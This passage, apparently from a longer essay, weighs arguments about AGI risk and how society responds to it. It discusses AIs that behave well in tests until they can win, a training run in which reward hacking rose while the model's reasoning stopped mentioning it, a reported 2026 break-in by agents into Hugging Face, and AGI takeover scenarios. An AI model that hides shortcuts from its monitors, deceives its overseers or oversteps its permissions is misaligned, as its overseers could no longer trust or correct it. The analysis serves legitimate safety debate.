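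Real plotters often misjudge their chances or get caught, and early AIs probably would too. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes several people who raise similar objections. One of them expects AIs to start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to learn. That seems right if AI improves slowly. But if an AGI needs only months to reach an adult level, it might be bad at deception for only a few weeks.

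The larger worry is *one-shot risk*, the danger that nobody can undo the first serious failure. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) focuses on the first point at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can still learn from failures before then, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take over. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. Carlsmith says the moon landing worked because engineers could practice in safer situations similar enough to the real one.

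He thinks much of the concern is that this kind of practice may not be possible with AI. An AGI that can't yet win against humans has a reason to behave well, but that reason may disappear once it can, so its good behavior in tests might not carry over. The engineers who planned the moon landing didn't have this problem, because they weren't testing something that could behave well just to pass.

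A first attempt can also fail without deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* draws an analogy with neural networks. For decades, most of them used a complicated mathematical function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked far better. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerous AI to use the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to find the simple methods that work.

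Geoffrey Irving has similar doubts about today's AI companies. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now works at Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed that he expects a "phase shift" when AI goes from human level to superhuman, and that all the existing evidence comes from before it. He remembered a DeepMind chatbot, Sparrow, that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it would write horribly racist poems.

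The Sparrow team could see what had gone wrong and try again. Irving worries that a serious enough alignment failure may not allow a second try, whereas a failed attempt at a more capable AI produces a weak one. He thinks the companies' plans could work, but he doesn't know of a strong argument that they will. He expects superintelligence in two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20.

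Shah expects people to see most problems coming, so he and Irving disagree about how much weight to give today's evidence. But even Shah thinks a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes in training can have big effects. An AI could therefore become more capable steadily but become dangerous suddenly.

### A warning sign that faded

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any of its products, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

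The model talked about shortcuts less during training but didn't take fewer of them. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

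If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This is evidence for part of Byrnes's argument, since a warning sign faded while the behavior got worse. It isn't an example of the King Lear problem, because nothing in the figures suggests that the model was biding its time or wanted power. The penalty just discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts.

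The result is also weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave. Such an AGI might do much of its thinking in a form that nobody can read, whereas LLMs reason in readable words. It might therefore be harder to monitor than an LLM from the start, even if nobody made Google's mistake.

George could point out that Google found the problem in a small training run and published the figures. He expects people to deal with AI's problems this way, by noticing them while they are small. Google could learn from this problem because the solutions revealed the shortcuts even when the model's reasoning didn't, and because the shortcuts did no lasting harm. Shah's median estimate in December 2025 was that monitoring models' reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years.

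## Whether people would respond and keep AI as a tool

A warning only helps if people act on it. George expects people to notice AI's problems and adapt. Byrnes replies by listing problems that everyone had already noticed by 2024 but that remained unsolved: Russia's war in Ukraine, the risk that a new pandemic or a nuclear war could start on any day, continued carbon emissions while people suffered from the changing climate, and deaths from cancer.

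Byrnes admits that he cherry-picked these examples, so they can't show how often people fail to solve obvious problems. He uses them only to argue that readers should treat "people will sort it out" as a hypothesis that someone has to defend.

### Why obvious problems go unsolved

People sometimes can't agree that a problem exists. Byrnes points out that false beliefs about vaccine safety are popular even though the evidence is solid and nobody has a strong economic interest in confusing people. AGI will be harder to agree about, because it is new, the worst dangers are in the future, and companies making money from early versions will want to play them down. Even people who accept a danger often won't give up much to prevent it. Byrnes thought preparations for the next pandemic were woefully inadequate in 2024, even though Covid was so recent. Governments can also waste the time they have.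 Before 2020, he would not have guessed that the US government would stop scientists from testing people for a new virus.

In other cases, the people who take a risk wouldn't suffer most of the harm. Byrnes thinks some biology labs would have to spend billions of dollars a year on insurance if they had to cover the harm a leak could do. A group experimenting with a dangerous AGI would keep the profits if things went well, but everyone might suffer if the AGI escaped.

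Some problems also involve an opponent that resists attempts to solve them. An invading army can block countermeasures, make threats and set its enemies against each other, and a clever AGI could do the same. It could also find people to work for it, despite the common claim that nobody would take orders from an AGI. Drug cartels find workers, and an AGI that paid well could hire people who didn't know who their employer was.

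Byrnes worries that alignment will be like curing cancer. Nearly everyone wants a cure, and researchers have plenty of patients to study, but finding one is very hard.

His best example of failed coordination is the Soviet biological weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling such weapons, and the Soviet Union ratified it in 1975. By then the Soviets had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that grew to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Other governments were suspicious, but the treaty had no inspectors. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the program, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

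Almost everyone agreed that biological weapons were bad, yet the world's largest program ran for years despite a treaty that banned it. An agreement not to build a dangerous AGI might be even harder to check, since a weapons plant at least needs buildings and fermenters.

The response to ozone depletion supports George's side. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By September 1987, governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. When someone in eastern China started making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the gas, and emissions fell after scientists published the finding.

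People noticed the ozone hole in 1985 and adapted in under two and a half years, partly because research had begun long before the damage was obvious. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, so governments already knew the likely cause. It also helped that a few large companies made most CFCs and that cheating left traces in the air.

George could say that AGI will cause small problems before big ones, which would give people practice. Byrnes expects many of them to draw the wrong lesson. They might fix the small problem in a way that won't work on a larger one, then ask what everyone was so worried about. In early 2020, pundits mocked concern about Covid by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu, while cases were growing exponentially. Google accidentally penalized mentioning shortcuts, which shows how a fix can remove a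 symptom without solving the problem.

### Who would run the companies

When people say they want AI to remain a tool, as George does, Byrnes asks whether they expect AGIs to eventually found and run almost all companies.

Some say AGIs won't replace human founders, because the best humans will always be better at founding companies. Byrnes suspects these people don't really believe AGI is possible. He argues that an AGI could gather a thousand lifetimes of experience, and if it needed a body, it could hire a person to carry a camera and repeat what it whispered in their ear. Others think humans and AGIs will be about equally good. Byrnes argues that AGIs would still displace human founders, because there are only so many talented people, while anyone with software as good as Warren Buffett could run a copy on every available chip.

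Another answer is that the law will forbid companies from letting AGIs make decisions. Byrnes thinks companies would easily get around such a law by having a human sign the paperwork for whatever the AGIs decided.

Byrnes is most drawn to the answer that people will want to run their own businesses and just ask AGIs for advice. He calls this a beautiful vision and wishes he believed it, but he thinks it would fail if even one person wondered why they should start one great business when they could start 100,000.

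He imagines that person founding Everything, Inc., which runs millions of AGIs that look for opportunities and start their own businesses. One makes solar cells in the desert, another runs biology experiments and patents the results, and another gets permits for a gas station in Hoboken. The profits buy more chips, which run more AGIs. Byrnes calls this a caricature and says the same thing could happen gradually across many firms.

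A human employee at headquarters would have little idea what was going on. To understand even one AGI's decisions, they would have to learn everything it had learned about its business, which would be a huge research project. If they interfered without understanding, they would make the decisions slower and worse, and the company would lose customers to a rival with less oversight. Byrnes thinks the word "tool" no longer fits such AGIs, even if they are perfectly well behaved.

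Another answer is that companies as we know them won't exist, because AGIs will have killed or disempowered everyone. This is the outcome Byrnes expects, but he doesn't argue for it there.

The weak point in this argument is the step from profit to certainty. Byrnes says that when something is possible and extremely profitable, it will definitely happen sooner or later unless other forces prevent it. Other forces sometimes prevent profitable things for decades. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987, and most European countries grow no genetically modified crops. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who led the writing of President Trump's AI Action Plan, expects something similar with AI. In September 2025 he told Wiblin that screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions would use regulation to protect their jobs, and that some laws already blocked AI mental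 health services.

"Trivial to work around" seems too strong. A business also needs bank accounts, permits and courts that enforce its contracts. Governments don't catch every company with a fake owner, but a conglomerate earning trillions would be hard to miss.

Byrnes has two good replies. A country that didn't enforce the rules could become much richer than its neighbors, which would put pressure on them to relax their own. And AGI might be much easier to hide than a nuclear power station. Governments would know where to look if it needed a giant data center, but if it can run on a gaming graphics card, as Byrnes guesses, they would have to watch millions of homes. Nobody knows which is true. His argument shows that keeping AI as a tool would take a lot of continuous effort by many governments, but not that they would fail.

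Byrnes has a similar objection to the idea that "we" could simply stop deploying AGIs if they turned out to be dangerous. A hobbyist who gives an AGI internet access has deployed it, even if the large companies decide not to deploy theirs. The AGI also wouldn't have to wait for anyone to give it money or computers.

Ball sees a similar future, although he is much less worried about AI escaping control. He thinks an AI that wanted power would probably create a lot of economic value instead of staging an uprising, because corporations have been the most successful conquerors of the modern era. That sounds a lot like Everything, Inc. If it happened, outcomes would depend less on human supervisors and more on the AGIs' own motives, which is the problem Byrnes wants George to work on.

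### The case for waiting to regulate

Ball wants to wait before regulating AI, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. He worries that early rules are hard to undo and may be aimed at the wrong thing. For instance, a law written to stop AI from going rogue could wipe out the open-source models that would keep a few companies from becoming too powerful.

He also thinks nobody knows enough about the technology yet. A future AI might learn on the job by keeping a very long record of what it has read or by changing its own internal settings, and in his view these would need completely different rules. Byrnes's predictions support this point. A brain-like AGI would keep changing itself, and if it could train on a gaming card, a law that applied only to models trained with enormous computing power would not cover it.

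Ball did change his mind when the evidence changed. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. In 2025, after new models that reason step by step impressed him, Ball supported its successor, SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

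He also makes exceptions for acting early. He favors transparency rules because they would help in almost any future, and he supports preparing for well-defined threats. One of his examples is adopting post-quantum cryptography before anyone has a quantum computer that can break today's codes.

This is a strong argument against writing detailed AGI laws now, which Byrnes was unenthusiastic about anyway, but a much weaker one against research. A bad theory of social drives doesn't bind anyone, and researchers can drop it next year. Ball himself says that people need more confidence to impose a policy on millions of others than to make a bet of their own, and George's choice of what to study is a personal bet.

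### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in a report that August. The response to the break-in is a partial test of whether people notice and adapt.

The first reactions were quick. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause its model training. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200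 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every major AI company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at a global agreement. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

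Amodei followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training, as well as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

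David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses building small custom models could not. Amodei's company would gain from rules that kept out competitors, so the concern is fair. But the objection is mainly to applying the rules to small developers, and a law could exempt them.

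Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China.

Governments acted too. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain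 would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international compact.

Very little of this was binding by early December. Burnham's appeal has no legal force, and California's suit is still only a claim. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

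Congress has three serious bills to consider. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. It would let a federal agency limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to survive a possible presidential veto.

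Legislators passed the main binding rules before the attack, when there had been no incident like it to react to. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

George could still find much support for his view in this record. The attack did little lasting damage, and within five months rival companies were asking for limits on themselves. Unlike Byrnes's Covid pundits, Amodei warned that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That counts against Byrnes's expectation that people will see a small problem and relax.

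Byrnes could reply that agreeing about a danger is easier than acting on it. Each company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic's first step was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland thinks even this would help somewhat if the company kept it up, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

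Five months isn't long for a legislature, and the ozone treaty took more than two years. But if Amodei is right about the swarm, the danger could arrive as early as March 2027, before the SAFE AI Act's main provisions could be in force. Although people noticed quickly, they are adapting slowly, and so far the record fits Byrnes's view of governments better than George's. It fits George's view of the people building AI fairly well.

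The response also relied on earlier work. Amodei says slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Yet he had been involved in research on AI risk since 2016, and METR already existed when OpenAI needed someone to investigate.

All of this concerns LLM agents, so it is weak evidence about brain-like AGI. A handful of well-known companies build the strongest LLMs, and METR could examine the reasoning the agents had written out. None of that has to be true of an AGI built on the cortical algorithm, especially if the method is public and cheap to run. The new auditors and evaluators might still be useful if a large company built such an AGI, but a hobbyist wouldn't have signed the accord.
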